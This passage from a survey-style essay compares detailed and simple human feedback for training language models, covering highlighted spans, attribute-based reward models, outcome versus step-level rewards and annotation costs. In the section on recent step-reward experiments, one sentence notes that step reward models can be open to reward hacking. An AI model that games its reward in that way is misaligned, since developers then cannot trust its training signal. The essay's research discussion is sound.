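Each method took annotators about six minutes and cost $1.65 per question. In that time, they marked and corrected one answer when giving detailed feedback, or compared four when giving preferences, so detailed feedback took about four times as long per answer. It still produced the better model for the same money. One reason may be that overall preferences were hard to learn. The preference reward model predicted annotators' choices only 57 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for the model that compared completeness.

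### Turning marked passages into better answers

*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) used marked passages without training a reward model. Annotators highlighted what they liked and disliked in pairs of long responses and ticked reasons from a list. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right. Each rewrite gave a training pair, with the new version treated as better than the one before it.

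Annotators took 455 seconds per pair of responses, only 9 percent longer than the 419 seconds they took to choose the better one. Based on human judges' ratings of the trained models, the model trained on rewrites would beat the one trained on simple choices about 73 percent of the time, with a 95 percent interval from 51 to 81 percent. Training on every intermediate version was not significantly better than training on only the first and last.

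The study did not test rewrites made without the highlights. In Jin and colleagues' experiment with users' complaints, most of the improvement came from rewriting alone, so some of the gain here may also have come from rewriting rather than from the annotators' comments. It's also unknown whether the method would improve far larger models.

Annotators rarely highlighted exactly the same passages. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that this isn't real disagreement, since nobody had to mark every fault and annotators might have accepted each other's marks. That argument works for rewriting, where any justified mark can improve the response, but less well for training an error detector, which would learn that unmarked faults are acceptable. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by using larger segments. Their annotators seldom agreed on the exact boundaries of an error, but they agreed 92 percent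 of the time on whether a sentence contained a factual error.

### When attribute scores made predictions worse

*Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) found that more detailed feedback could produce a worse reward model for images. The study used about 5,000 computer-generated images, each with satisfaction ratings from nine people. One reward model learned to predict the average rating directly. The others first predicted up to 12 attributes, such as whether the image was distorted, looked photorealistic or showed the objects in the prompt, and then combined those predictions into an overall score.

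The direct model predicted people's ratings of new images better when both kinds of model were trained on the same number of images. Its advantage was larger when both had the same labeling budget. If every label costs the same, labeling 100 images with an overall score and 12 attributes costs as much as labeling 1,300 images with only an overall score.

This does not show that people's attribute ratings are useless, because AI models supplied the attribute scores. The attribute model was also at a disadvantage because its overall score could depend only on the listed attributes, while the direct model could use anything in its representation of the image and prompt. In a further test, where people compared the images that each reward model ranked highest, the attribute model did about as well as the direct model. People preferred the direct model's choice 25.6 percent of the time and the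 attribute model's 24.9 percent, and were unsure about the rest.

Collins and colleagues then made up a definition of a good image based on how photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic it was. A reward model trained on those three attributes beat the direct model. Adding the other image-quality attributes helped little, and accuracy fell sharply when the model had only the irrelevant ones. Finer feedback thus helped when the researchers knew which attributes mattered, and they knew here because they had written the definition.

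### Judging the outcome or every step

People can judge a model's final answer or each step of its reasoning. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues had people check each step of a model's solutions to mathematics problems. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) reports that a verifier trained on these labels performed about 8 percent better than one trained on final answers.

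A wrong final answer doesn't show which step failed, but many outcomes together may. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that under certain conditions, learning from outcomes does not take vastly more examples than learning from steps. Their method resembles using regression to recover story scores from list scores. It finds the step rewards whose sums best match the outcomes, and then trains on those rewards as if people had supplied them. With N outcomes for sequences of H steps, the error in the estimated value of a new strategy is at most on the order of

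H^(3/2) × √(C log(M/δ) / N).

M is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. C measures how well the data covers the new strategy. It is the largest ratio between how often the strategy takes an action in some situation and how often the data contains that action there. Under this guarantee, halving the error requires four times as many outcomes, and doubling the number of steps requires eight times as many if C stays the same.

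The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The outcome is exactly the sum of the step rewards, so raters make no mistakes.
- One of the candidate reward functions is correct.
- The data includes every action that the new strategy might take, in the situations where it would take it.
- What happens next depends only on the current situation and action, not on how the system got there.

The last assumption lets different sequences share situations, as overlapping lists share stories. Without this overlap, rewards that are too high for early steps and too low for later ones could still add up to the correct total.

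Suppose a task has 20 steps with two options each, the choices in the data were made at random, and the new strategy always picks the first option. If the situation is only the step number, each of the strategy's choices appears in half the data, so C is 2. If the situation also includes every earlier choice, C rises to about a million, because the strategy's complete sequence appears only once in about a million attempts. The guarantee is then nearly useless. Language models are closer to this second case when each word counts as a step, because the situation includes everything written so far. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

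The result also assumes that the data already exists. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar guarantee for systems that collect data as they learn. However, it also gives a two-step problem where the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of reward parameters when the system learns from outcomes, but only with the square of that number when it learns from step rewards.

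### Recent experiments with step rewards

Researchers increasingly derive step rewards from outcomes instead of asking people for them. In Math-Shepherd, a model completes a solution several times from a given step, and the method records how often it reaches the right answer (*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, 2026). If 6 of 8 attempts started before a step succeed, but 1 of 8 started after it does, the step was probably a mistake. Jia and colleagues prove that the change in the success rate, here −5/8, is a sound reward for the step. Using the success rate itself as the reward can lead to a worse strategy.

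In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model judge each step of a solution and then the final answer, but rewarded it only for judging the final answer correctly. The model learned to find faulty steps well from 3,200 solutions with outcome labels. *SPRM* (2026) also uses only outcomes to estimate how much each step contributed.

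Step rewards can still improve training. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), AI agents for data analysis did better with step rewards than with outcome rewards alone, scoring 78.7 percent on one benchmark and 64.8 percent on another. With outcome rewards alone, the agents' behavior became less varied and their reward stopped rising after 200 training steps.

The advantage is less consistent outside mathematics. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared reward models that judge steps with ones that judge only the outcome in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*. On mathematics, where people labeled the steps, a standard step-based model beat its outcome-based counterpart. Across 14 subjects, where a language model labeled the steps, the two performed about equally well. The best model judged only the outcome, but wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

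Lee and colleagues attribute this partly to errors in the automatic step labels and partly to the length of the reasoning. Suppose a reward model wrongly rejects 5 percent of correct steps, these wrong rejections are independent, and one rejected step is enough to reject a solution. The model will accept 60 percent of correct 10-step solutions but only 13 percent of correct 40-step ones. It will also reject a solution that corrects an earlier mistake.

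*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that step labels are also hard to define when it is unclear what counts as a correct intermediate step. According to *VeriGate* (2026), reward models for steps can be biased and open to reward hacking, while a reliable check of the final answer is hard to exploit. But outcome-based methods need a check like this, such as a known solution to a mathematics problem. A user's approval of a news summary is less reliable because the user may be mistaken.

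### The price of each judgment

A finer rating that costs k times as much as a simpler one is worth collecting if a system learns more from N finer ratings than from kN simpler ones. The three annotation studies show how much k can vary.

| Study | Simpler judgment | More detailed judgment | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CH-Wang and colleagues | Choose the better of two long responses | Also mark passages and give reasons | 1.09 |
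| Collins and colleagues | Choose the better of two images overall | Compare them on eight attributes | 3.5 |
| Wu and colleagues | Compare four answers | Mark and correct one answer | About 4 per answer |

Detailed feedback takes little extra effort when most of the work is reading or checking. To say reliably whether a list of five news stories contains a fabrication, a fact-checker may have to investigate all five. Pointing to the fabricated story then takes a few more seconds, and developers who ask only for a score lose most of what the fact-checker learned. A casual reader who scores the list at a glance hasn't done that checking, so they would need much longer to give more detail, or would have to guess.

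Detailed feedback also takes work to set up. CH-Wang and colleagues ran a pilot to find out which attributes mattered. Three annotators commented freely on 100 responses, and the researchers turned the comments into a list of 39 reasons. This is one way to solve the problem Collins and colleagues encountered, though a list made for long answers about documents may not suit another task. Wu and colleagues reviewed test annotations from about 70 applicants, hired 15 of the applicants, and kept checking their work. They caution that users of a released product may not give such clean feedback.

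CH-Wang and colleagues suggest letting users mark passages instead of giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but they have not tested this. A user who has already noticed an invented quotation could highlight it in seconds.
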